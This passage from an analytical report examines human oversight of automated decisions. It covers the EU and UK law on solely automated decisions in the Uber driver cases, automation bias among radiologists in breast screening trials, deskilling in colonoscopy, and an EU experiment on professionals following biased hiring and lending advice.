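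The judgment also worried public bodies. The Dutch tax administration uses software to select tax returns and benefit applications, and the responsible minister asked for advice on whether Article 22 covers this. The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gave its advice in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). A member of parliament later asked whether the European Court's reading was stricter than the regulator's (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens*, 2025). The concern is understandable, because software that chooses whom to investigate can affect people long before an official makes a formal decision.

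### What counts as an explanation

In February 2025 the same court explained in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) what people can demand to know about automated decisions. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet suggested the customer might not pay.

The customer is entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to their data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation is therefore not enough. The judges suggested that a company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. An Uber driver, for example, might learn that the system would not have raised an alarm without three particular trips.

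Such an explanation is useful because the driver can check it. They may have messages from the passengers on those trips, or proof that a road was closed. But it can also mislead, because if 20 factors contributed to a score, a company could cite the one easiest to defend and leave out a more questionable one. Courts or regulators would need access to the system to notice this.

A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right to know. National law cannot require that trade secrets always take priority. Having a regulator or court decide seems fairer than leaving the choice to the company, though it is slow for someone who has just lost their income.

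### Dutch guidance, British law and a proposed change

These judgments give organisations little practical advice on how to arrange human involvement. The Dutch regulator tried to supply some in draft guidance that drew on European guidelines, research, court decisions and its staff's experience, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). The draft covered human factors, technology and design, process, and governance. The final version, published in July 2025, expects human assessors to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. By this standard, a reviewer at Uber who confirmed that a detour had triggered a rule would also have to look for an innocent explanation.

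The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put the idea into British law, replacing the British version of Article 22 with provisions that took effect in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether there is meaningful involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling.

| | Dutch guidance | British Act |
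|---|---|---|
| Status | Advice on applying the GDPR | Binding law |
| What it adds | Detail on people, design, process and governance | A statutory definition that refers to profiling |
| Fully automated decisions with serious effects | Still banned unless one of the GDPR's three exceptions applies | Generally allowed with safeguards, but restricted for sensitive data |

The British definition is clearer than the EU's wording, but less depends on it, because a British company that admits to having no meaningful human involvement can usually still go ahead if it informs people, hears their objections and offers human intervention and a way to contest the decision. This removes much of the incentive to invent a human reviewer, but it also means that a person gets involved only after the harm, and only if someone complains. The American insurance figures suggest that most people don't complain.

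The EU may move in a similar direction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. The three exceptions would remain, but a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Uber might then argue that it needs automatic suspensions to run its service, and drivers would have to rely on the safeguards that apply after a suspension. The European Parliament and the Council must agree to the change before it becomes law.

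### The legal test and what it leaves out

Together, the guidelines and the Amsterdam judgment suggest a test with four elements. The table shows how it applies to an employee who reviews a driver's account.

| Element | What the employee needs | Evidence a company could show |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The power and competence to keep the account open | Training records, and cases in which employees rejected the software's accusation |
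| Information | The relevant facts, including the driver's side | Trip records, messages and interview notes |
| Time | Long enough to examine them | Caseloads and access logs |
| Actual consideration | A judgement about this particular driver | Written reasons that refer to the facts of the case |

The European guidelines require the reviewer to consider the data, so the reviewer must have time to read the file, though the guidelines don't list time as a separate requirement. Actual consideration is the hardest element to prove. A language model can now write specific and plausible reasons for any decision, so a well-written note in the file is weaker evidence that the reviewer considered the data than it was in 2018.

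The test partly resembles the conditions of Sterz and colleagues, with authority corresponding to causal power and information to epistemic access. It has no clear equivalent of fitting intentions, so the company would probably pass even if an employee studied every file closely while trying to meet a target for removals. The test also doesn't measure results, so Uber could satisfy it with reviewers who think carefully but are wrong a third of the time.

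The test of human involvement also leaves out fairness between groups, since it does not require anyone to compare removals across drivers. Customers' ratings may reflect prejudice about a driver's accent or skin colour, and even a conscientious reviewer who sees one driver at a time is unlikely to notice. Discrimination law may provide a remedy.

Human involvement can also leave a driver with fewer rights to challenge a decision. Under Article 22, the rights to state one's view and contest the decision are safeguards for automated decisions, so they do not apply when a human has genuinely decided. In the case of the Uber driver who got an interview, the court accepted that a person had taken part, so it did not find that Uber had wrongly refused the driver's request for information.

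The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 addresses part of this problem for drivers and couriers. It requires a human to take any decision to suspend or close an account, and gives the worker written reasons and a right to a review. It also bars platforms from punishing employees for overseeing their systems, which would have helped the clerks in Poland. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. While it was still a proposal, James Farrar, general secretary of ADCU, predicted that it would be "a pointless paper tiger" unless governments enforced it.

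The Uber cases give some support to that scepticism. Drivers first complained in 2020, and six years later the main fine is still under appeal. A large fine gives other companies a reason to change, but none of the money goes to the drivers who lost income, who have to sue for compensation. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, told Reuters that it is preparing a class action. Transparency came just as slowly. When Uber removed the four drivers in the Amsterdam case, it sent three of them a message accusing them of fraud without saying what they had done. Uber could easily have included a list of the suspicious trips, which might have let an innocent driver clear up the mistake within days.

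Another lawsuit tests whether Article 22 can work for decisions that software makes continuously. In WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from a Dutch summons, a foundation acting for drivers in seven countries alleges that Uber also breaks the ban by automatically setting their pay and deciding who is offered each ride. Economists the foundation commissioned estimate that 48% of the Dutch drivers in their data came to earn less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. Uber has not yet responded to these figures in court, and the extract does not include results for the other 52%.

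If the foundation is right about the law, having an employee review each offer would be a poor remedy. Passengers expect a car within minutes, so the employee would have to approve offers almost as fast as the software made them. Drivers would probably gain more from someone who regularly checks how the system distributes pay and work, has the power to change its rules, and must respond when drivers show that it treats them badly.

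## Radiologists reading mammograms with AI

Radiologists who read mammograms with AI have advantages that Uber's reviewers may have lacked. They can see the image on the screen, have years of training in judging it, and need no special permission to disagree with the software. Yet in a 2023 experiment, wrong suggestions from a supposed AI system misled even very experienced radiologists. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, however, screening with AI found more cancers than screening without it. Both results are relevant to whether information about an AI system helps its overseers catch its errors.

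### How automation bias works

Automation bias, which Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mentions by name, can lead a radiologist to act on a wrong prompt from the AI or to overlook something because the AI didn't flag it. In breast screening, the first mistake can mean recalling a healthy woman for further tests, and the second can leave a cancer untreated.

Part of the explanation is that people search less for evidence against the machine. A team led by Jessie Gommers tracked radiologists' eyes as they read 150 examinations, half of them with cancer. Readers with AI spent more time on the areas it had flagged and less on the rest of the breast, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie's article *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. The team's paper, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, reports that they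 were also more accurate on average. A narrower search is therefore often efficient, but it becomes dangerous when the cancer lies outside the flagged area.

People also gain confidence from the machine's answer. A radiologist who would have hesitated over a faint shadow may feel sure once the software has classed it as harmless, and not look again. Human advisers can have the same effect. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment led by Susanne Gaube in which physicians received the same wrong advice from a supposed AI system or a supposed human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent in both cases.

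### An experiment with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI system, but the researchers had simulated its suggestions. The radiologists graded each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

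| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of the grades wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious the image was.

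The experiment shows that wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens in a clinic. As Sánchez points out, 12 errors in 40 cases is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. The percentages also compare readings with right and wrong suggestions rather than readings with and without AI, so part of the gap could arise because the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to read.

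Experience may protect readers better against AI errors in other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings on brain scans cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3%. The share did not change among very experienced readers, though each group contributed only 30 such ratings.

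### When explanations help

As a remedy, the EDPS recommends that systems show overseers confidence scores and a clear rationale for each decision.

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) tested explanations in the antidepressant experiment that the EDPS describes. Most of the 220 American clinicians were psychiatrists. The researchers simulated the recommendations and made one in three wrong. They scored each treatment choice from 0 to 1 using five experts' ratings. Without a recommendation, the clinicians averaged 0.357. Correct recommendations did not significantly raise this score, and wrong ones lowered it to 0.299. The score was lowest, at 0.262, when a wrong recommendation came with four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly led to it.

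The results suggest that the explanations did not protect the clinicians from wrong recommendations. They do not show that the explanations made the errors more convincing, because wrong recommendations without any explanation produced a score of 0.298, and the confidence intervals of the two results overlap a good deal. The clinicians' confidence in their own choices hardly changed, at 3.62 out of 5 with wrong advice and 3.67 with no advice, so they did not notice that they were choosing worse.

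This kind of explanation might fail because the four facts were true of the patient whether or not the drug was suitable. A clinician could check each one, find it correct, and still have no sign that the recommendation was wrong.

A 2026 experiment by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had a better result, with explanations making radiologists less likely to follow the AI's errors. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the researchers manipulated the AI's output on breast images. Radiologists who saw the output first followed the error in 65 of 180 cases. When they read the image first, they abandoned a correct impression for the wrong recommendation in 61 of 180. Explanations roughly halved both rates and helped less experienced readers more.

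This does not necessarily contradict the antidepressant experiment. Explanations for medical images often highlight the areas that influenced the output, so a radiologist can look at a highlighted area and see that the tissue is normal. The clinicians choosing drugs had nothing comparable to check.

The rates for the two reading orders measure slightly different things, but their similarity suggests that forming an independent view first gives limited protection once the AI disagrees. General training may not be enough either. Sánchez describes a 2026 trial with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. Those who received language-model advice with planted errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received the unmodified advice. Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so it may have reduced the effect without removing it.

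### The Swedish screening trial

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each examination. The MASAI trial compared this double reading with screening in which AI helped decide how many radiologists were needed. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one or the other in 2021 and 2022 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

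In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of examinations. The radiologists could see the score from the start. Marks around suspicious areas were hidden at first, and the radiologists were instructed to turn them on at the end of their own reading. They were also told to recall women in about the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but radiologists made every final decision.

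*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the trial's main result, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round or within two years of a woman's last screening.

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
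|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44.2% fewer readings. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that screening with AI was not more than 20% worse, which it did.

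The increase in sensitivity should be interpreted cautiously. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the rates in the table correspond to only about 11 fewer interval cancers (about 82 with AI and 93 without it). Chance may explain part of the remaining 65. Others would probably have surfaced in later years, and some might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Reassuringly, most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the AI group had no more of the least aggressive early cancers. But the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

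### Why this arrangement may have worked

The trial tested several changes together, so nobody can be certain which of them mattered. One likely reason for the results is that the risk score was informative. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study, found that the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening detected. The developers had set up the system to give that score to only about a tenth of all examinations, so having a second radiologist read those was a good use of time.

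The designers also wanted the score to influence the radiologists, hoping they would look harder at high-risk images and be slower to recall women with low-risk ones. Automation bias is harmful when people rely on a signal more than its accuracy justifies, but some influence is useful if the signal is accurate.

The marks were easy to check because each one pointed to a place the radiologist could inspect. The radiologists had also finished most of their own search before turning the marks on. Judging by the Pesapane experiment, searching first would not by itself explain much of the result.

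The radiologists were willing to disagree with the system. They recalled only 38.9% of the women in the riskiest group, rejecting about 400 of 655 warnings, although they had been told to recall a woman unless the finding was obviously false. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, and they could learn from the follow-up examinations of women they recalled. Hernström and colleagues note that the increase in detection had been 20% among the first 80,000 women, and suggest that readers may have come to trust the system more as they got used to it, a change that is welcome as long as the system is right.

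A different arrangement can lose some of these advantages. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, AI replaced the first of two readers. Second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first opinion if it came from AI rather than a human. Final accuracy was still lower with AI, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because the system raised too many false alarms at the chosen threshold for the better checking to offset.

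### Cancers that the system misses

In the MASAI trial, radiologists working with AI did at least as well as two radiologists. The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it does not show how much the radiologists improved on the AI. Gaube and colleagues distinguish error detection, in which a person catches a system's mistakes, from synergy, in which the two together do better than either alone. The trial measured neither directly. It measured the errors that remained after oversight, but not the share of the AI's errors that the radiologists caught (*d* in the Polish case).

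The rejected warnings involve only one type of error. The other type is a cancer that the AI gives a low score, and readers may be much worse at catching it. Adnan Taib and colleagues had ten British screening readers assess 60 cases, first without AI and six weeks later with a commercial system. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the system had missed the cancer in 14 cases, and in these the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI (about ten cancers) to 39% with it (five or six).

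This result is compatible with MASAI. Let *m* be the share of cancers that the system misses, *l* the sensitivity readers lose on those cancers, and *g* the sensitivity they gain on the cancers it flags. Readers find more cancers overall if the gain outweighs the loss:

(1 − m)·g > m·l

In the British experiment, *l* was 32 percentage points, and the system missed 35% of the 40 cancers in the test set. Readers would therefore need to gain more than 17 points on the cancers the system caught to detect more cancers overall. With the same *l*, if a system missed only 10% of cancers, a gain of about 3.6 points would be enough. AI can therefore improve screening while making radiologists worse at catching its mistakes. Someone who values oversight only for its results can accept this, provided the system stays as good as it was in the trial. If it deteriorates, for example after a hospital buys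 new mammography equipment, the radiologists may be slow to notice.

In the Swedish arrangement, a cancer with a low score gets only one reader, who knows from the start that the system rated the examination low-risk. In the Norwegian data, the system gave the top score to only 45% of interval cancers. Many of the others were probably invisible on the image, but some were visible.

The trial also gives little information about fairness. It did not record race or ethnicity, although up to 35% of the women in the target population have an immigrant background. It used one AI system and one make of mammography machine. Women learned about the trial from their invitations and could refuse to take part, and 172 of 106,106 refused.

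### What an overseer needs to know

These experiments suggest a demanding definition of transparency toward the overseer. It should consist of information that separates this system's right outputs from its wrong ones, at the time of the decision. Probability theory gives a way to test whether something on the screen, such as a warning or an explanation, meets this standard. Call it the signal. After seeing it, an overseer should revise the odds that the output is wrong as follows:

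odds of error after = odds of error before × P(signal if wrong) ÷ P(signal if right)

If a system is wrong in 10% of cases, the odds of error are 1 to 9. If a warning appears on 60% of wrong outputs and 6% of right ones, seeing it multiplies those odds by ten. The flagged output then has about a 53% chance of being wrong and deserves a second look. An explanation that looks equally convincing for right and wrong outputs doesn't change the odds, so the chance of an error stays at 10%, however detailed the explanation is.

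The list of facts in the antidepressant experiment was probably close to this second case. It might still have helped a patient who wanted to contest the choice, much as a list of suspicious trips helps an Uber driver. A highlighted area on a mammogram can help the overseer more, because the AI is more likely to highlight an area with nothing suspicious in it when its output is wrong.

The information must be about this particular system, because general warnings that AI makes mistakes do not help anyone decide which output to doubt. Sánchez cites the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers later found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians seeing alerts one patient at a time could not have worked out these rates, so the hospital has to measure them and pass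 them on, ideally for each type of patient.

Timing matters because radiologists can use a well-calibrated confidence score to decide which of today's images to read twice, but they can't use an annual accuracy report that way. The score does not help with errors that the system makes confidently. If a cancer gets a risk score of 2, the score does not distinguish it from thousands of healthy breasts with the same score. To catch it, the radiologist needs other information, such as the woman's earlier mammograms or the opinion of a second reader who has not seen the score.

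Overseers also need to recognise when the AI is right. In a 2024 trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians diagnosed difficult cases with or without access to GPT-4, then a leading language model. Their median score was 76% with access and 74% without, while the model alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little, but a plausible reason is that checking a diagnosis takes nearly as much work as making one, whereas checking a mark on an image takes seconds. Models have improved greatly since then, so an overseer who cannot recognise good advice now misses more correct answers.

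### Loss of skill

An overseer who relies on AI may gradually lose the ability to check it, as Bainbridge's argument about lack of practice would predict. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the video.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% after. The drop is large, but the study was not randomised. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so a heavier workload might explain some of the drop (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The patients examined without AI after its introduction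 may also have differed from those examined before.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
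|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group differed significantly between the first and last periods. The study could have missed a modest loss of skill, particularly since some inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last period. Trainees also normally improve over a year or more of practice, which could hide some loss.

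Pedersen and colleagues point out that the doctors in the Polish study were still using AI in other examinations when they worked without it, while those in the Norwegian study had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. This is reassuring for a doctor who moves to a hospital without AI, but less so for oversight, because an overseer has to catch errors while the system is in use.

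MASAI did not test whether its radiologists became worse at reading mammograms without AI. Sánchez proposes regular checks of unaided performance, though nobody yet knows how often they would be needed. To check this performance, a screening programme could have two radiologists read each examination in a small random sample without the AI output. Running the AI on the same images afterwards would also show which cancers the radiologists found and the AI missed.

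## A European experiment on biased hiring and lending advice

The Swedish screening trial could not show whether screening worked equally well for different groups of women. Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, studied equal treatment directly, in hiring and lending. They told some professionals that an AI system took gender and nationality into account and could lead them to discriminate. These professionals followed its advice as often as others followed advice from a system that ignored both characteristics.

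### Three reasons to expect fairness from overseers

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, identify three claims in the literature about how human oversight makes AI fairer:

- Overseers correct bias. Police officers, for example, review an AI system's analysis of airline passenger data before deciding whom to investigate, partly in the hope that they will counterbalance its bias.
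- Overseers give accountability a human bearer. Software has no legal personality, so nobody can hold it liable, but a doctor who confirms an AI system's diagnosis can answer for the harm.
- Overseers bring empathy to the individual case. A teacher may discover that a student with poor marks is caring for siblings at home, and extend a deadline.

They conclude that the AI Act supports these aims only in part.

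The European study mainly tests the claim about bias. An experiment can test this claim by giving people different advice and comparing their decisions. Testing empathy requires an overseer who learns something about a real person's life, and the professionals in the study saw only six facts about each applicant. Whether a person should answer for a machine's error is a legal and moral question, though an experiment could show whether people take more care when they expect to be held responsible.

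### The summing task and the loan

For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) first recruited real applicants. In February 2023, 528 people in Germany and Italy spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, and solved 61 sums on average. They also decided how much they would repay if someone lent them 100 points that grew to 300. They could keep everything, but on average they chose to return 108 points.

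The researchers used these results to train a fair and a biased model for each task. All the models used age, education, income and an "interview score" from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The biased models also used gender and nationality. Leaving these out reduced accuracy from just over 91% to 84.5%. These figures may be too high because the researchers did not test the models on a separate set of applicants.

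That summer, 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one person from each pair to hire or lend to. HR professionals earned four points for each sum their new employee had solved, minus a wage of 100 points, while bankers received whatever the borrower repaid. A hundred points were worth €4.30.

The AI gave each applicant an overall grade and a separate grade for every characteristic. A professional using the biased AI could therefore see that a man got a plus for his gender and a woman got a minus. The researchers explained beforehand how the system worked and asked questions to check that people understood the experiment. About a third of those who began the survey failed these checks and could not continue.

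### What the professionals chose

| Advice | Professionals | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 460 | They favoured women | Germans favoured German applicants; Italians had no clear preference |
| Fair AI | 474 | They favoured neither | Germans still favoured German applicants |
| Biased AI | 477 | Men gained, and male professionals now favoured them | Italian applicants lost ground |

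The differences were small. In the regression for the group without AI, a professional choosing between a woman and an otherwise similar man picked the woman about 54% of the time. German professionals picked an Italian over an otherwise similar German about 44% of the time, and Italian professionals did so about 51% of the time. For the groups with AI, Gaudeul and colleagues plot the effects but don't give exact values. They write in their summary that the biased AI introduced a bias against women, but in their detailed analysis they describe its effect on choices between men and women as a reduction in discrimination against men.

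The researchers conclude that professionals overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own discriminatory preferences. The evidence for this is stronger for nationality than for gender. Before making any choices, 51% of the professionals said they preferred male applicants, yet those without AI favoured women, and their stated gender preferences did not predict whom they chose.

The study also tested the economist T. A. Khan's concern that fair advice might help a prejudiced person discriminate more precisely. Suppose a woman's work would be worth 7 and a man's 6, and an employer hires a woman only if she is better by at least 2. With perfect advice, the employer sees a difference of 1 and hires the man. Without advice, the employer has to guess, and may overestimate the difference and hire the woman. The experiment found no sign of this effect, since the professionals' preferences influenced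 their choices about equally with and without AI. But this was a weak test, because the professionals hardly used the advice, so it could not have made their discrimination much more precise.

### Advice that had little influence

Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the largest difference in the experiment, professionals chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If advice against an applicant worked as strongly as advice in favour, the AI's influence was at most about 10 percentage points (55% − 45%), using the same measure as for the German credit score.

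*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the conference paper on the experiment, calls this behaviour algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. The HR professionals would have hired better performers if they had followed the advice. With the biased AI, they hired people who had solved about 60 sums, while the people it recommended had solved about 65. The people recommended by the fair AI had solved about 61.

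But aversion may not be the whole explanation. The professionals without AI earned no more than they would have by choosing at random, and the applicants' characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in their choices. Many may have had no idea how age or income relates to a person's ability to add numbers, and some may not have tried very hard.

The professionals followed neither AI system much, and they did not trust the biased one any less than the fair one. In an early account, the EU Policy Lab (2024), which ran the study, wrote that overseers had "largely ignored AI advice". In *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), it instead emphasised the main finding, that they were just as likely to follow a biased system as a fair one. Both statements are true, but the second on its own could suggest that the professionals obeyed the biased AI.

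The researchers' conclusion that oversight did not prevent discrimination also depends on what the professionals' choices are compared with. Their choices were less favourable to women and Italians with the biased AI's advice than without AI. But the AI gave gender high importance, so it would almost certainly have favoured men much more strongly than the professionals did if it had decided alone. The professionals weakened its bias largely by choosing almost at random, so they also lost the benefit of its useful advice.

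### Why the warning made no difference

The professionals had information that most overseers lack. They knew that the biased AI used gender and nationality, and they could see from the separate grades how this affected each applicant. They could have ignored the gender and nationality grades and used the rest. Yet they later rated the biased AI as no less fair than the fair one.

The professionals seem to have met every condition that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer except fitting intentions. They could choose either applicant and could see where the bias came in, but nobody had told them that correcting it was their job. Their pay depended only on the applicant's performance. An HR professional who always followed the biased AI would have hired someone who solved about five more sums, worth roughly 84 cents. The professionals therefore had a tiny financial incentive to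 follow the biased advice rather than correct it.

In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, several said they would put their employer's policy before their own view of what was fair. One asked whose perspective they were supposed to take, adding, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most did not know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override a system, and feedback on how their decisions turned out.

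Thirteen volunteers cannot show how common this attitude is, and the experiment had no employer whose interests could conflict with fairness. Still, the explanation is plausible. Deferring to an employer is sometimes reasonable, because a bank would treat its customers inconsistently if each employee applied their own idea of fairness. But the same deference can lead staff to carry out a discriminatory policy.

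The interviewees thought they were better than AI at judging "soft" qualities and how the facts of a case fit together. This confidence came partly from misunderstanding how the AI worked. The explanations listed a separate weight for each characteristic, so people assumed the AI just added up the weights, but the model could combine characteristics in more complicated ways.

They may still be right that people notice things a form leaves out. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, argues from a case study that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous credit cases. But professionals in the experiment tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, gender and age, with the strongest preference for nationality. If empathy follows the same pattern, a German loan officer may show less of it to an Italian applicant than to a German one.

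### Measuring fairness between groups

In a workshop with 14 researchers and designers, participants questioned whether removing sensitive characteristics is enough to make a system fair. The study's fair AI used only this method. The researchers had first tried to adjust the training data, but they could not protect gender and nationality at the same time, so they deleted both. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) explains that deletion may fail because a system that is not given gender can still harm one gender more than the other. Income, for instance, may differ between men and women for reasons unrelated to the job.

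We therefore have to look at outcomes. The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the job or loan. Error rates compare decisions with what people deserved, for example the share of qualified applicants an employer refuses. A group can have a lower selection rate because a smaller share of its members is qualified, but that does not explain a higher rate of wrongful refusals.

The next table uses invented numbers for 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with 500 qualified people in each group. An overseer reviews the system's refusals and reverses some of them.

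| | Men, system alone | Women, system alone | Men, with overseer | Women, with overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified but refused | 100 | 120 | 40 | 110 |
| Unqualified but accepted | 100 | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 46% | 56% | 47% |
| Wrongful refusals, as a share of the qualified | 20% | 24% | 8% | 22% |

The overseer improves accuracy, cutting total errors from 400 to 330, or from 20% of applicants to 16.5%. But the gap in selection rates grows from 4 to 9 percentage points, and the gap in wrongful refusals from 4 to 14.

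The overseer makes no new mistakes, but catches 60 of the 100 wrongful refusals of men and only 10 of the 120 of women, perhaps because men's unusual careers look familiar to them. This widens the gap. If *q* is a group's rate of wrongful refusals before oversight and *d*, as in the Polish case, is the share of errors caught, the rate afterwards is *q*(1 − *d*). This is 20% × 0.4 = 8% for men and 24% × 0.917 = 22% for women. The gap grows whenever *q·d*, the reduction in the rate, is larger for the group that was already better off.

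If the number of places is unlimited, no woman is worse off, since the overseer helped a few women too. Refusing the 60 men again would then be a perverse way to make the outcome more equal, and the remedy is to look harder at the women's files. But an employer with a fixed number of jobs cannot hire everyone the overseer rescues, so the additional men compete with qualified women.

The European study did not compare error rates in this way. It shows how gender and nationality affected choices between otherwise similar applicants, but not whether professionals passed over the better worker more often when she was a woman.

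### The American experiments behind the concern

The idea that people may use the same advice differently for different groups comes largely from *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019). The researchers recruited people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them for accurate predictions of how risky it would be to release defendants before trial. Some participants also saw a machine-learning model's risk score. Even those participants predicted less accurately than the model. Seeing the score also led them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants.

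These unequal responses are the "disparate interactions" of the title. A fairness test of the model alone can miss a bias that appears only when people use the model. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a later talk on experiments in pretrial release and lending, adds that risk scores made participants more risk-averse. Scores can therefore change how much weight people give a risk as well as their estimate of it. In court, this could lead judges to detain more people whose estimated risk has not changed.

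Later results vary widely. *BiasLab* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose candidates from each racial group equally often without AI, but selected the candidates favoured by a racially biased system up to 90% of the time, compared with 55% in the European study. These participants may have followed the advice more often because they had no strong preference that conflicted with it, whereas the European professionals had views on age, education and nationality.

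Gaudeul and colleagues also discuss research with more encouraging results. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci found in field experiments on recruitment that AI can help close the gender gap, partly because women expected fairer treatment and were more motivated to apply. Ekaterina Jussupow and colleagues found that people who were aware of gender stereotypes in society relied less on a gender-biased system. There is also field evidence that child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, narrowed racial disparities in an algorithm's recommendations.

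### From the experiment to a real office

The European experiment used real professionals and real money, which makes it stronger than a survey about imaginary candidates. But its tasks differed from actual hiring and lending, since adding numbers is unlike doing a job and returning money in a game is unlike repaying a mortgage. HR professionals received about €6 on average and bankers €4.40, and they didn't have to deal with angry applicants, discrimination claims or a manager.

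The set-up may also have encouraged discrimination. Before making any choices, the professionals had to say how important gender and nationality were to them and, unless they answered "irrelevant", which kind of applicant they preferred. The researchers then showed them their answers in a table. Recruiters would rarely be asked for such preferences at work, and being asked may have made gender seem a legitimate criterion.

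Twelve choices without feedback are also weak evidence of how people behave after months with a system. People might learn which recommendations to distrust, or they might stop checking them, as drivers do when automation usually works. Pressure to work quickly could raise the rate of agreement well above 55%. Discrimination law and training could make professionals more careful.

Because of these limits, the exact percentages are a poor guide to real offices. The failure to discount biased advice probably generalizes better, at least where nobody asks people to correct the bias and their pay depends on something other than correcting it. The experiment did not test what happens when an employer clearly asks for correction.

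### Norms, records and rewards

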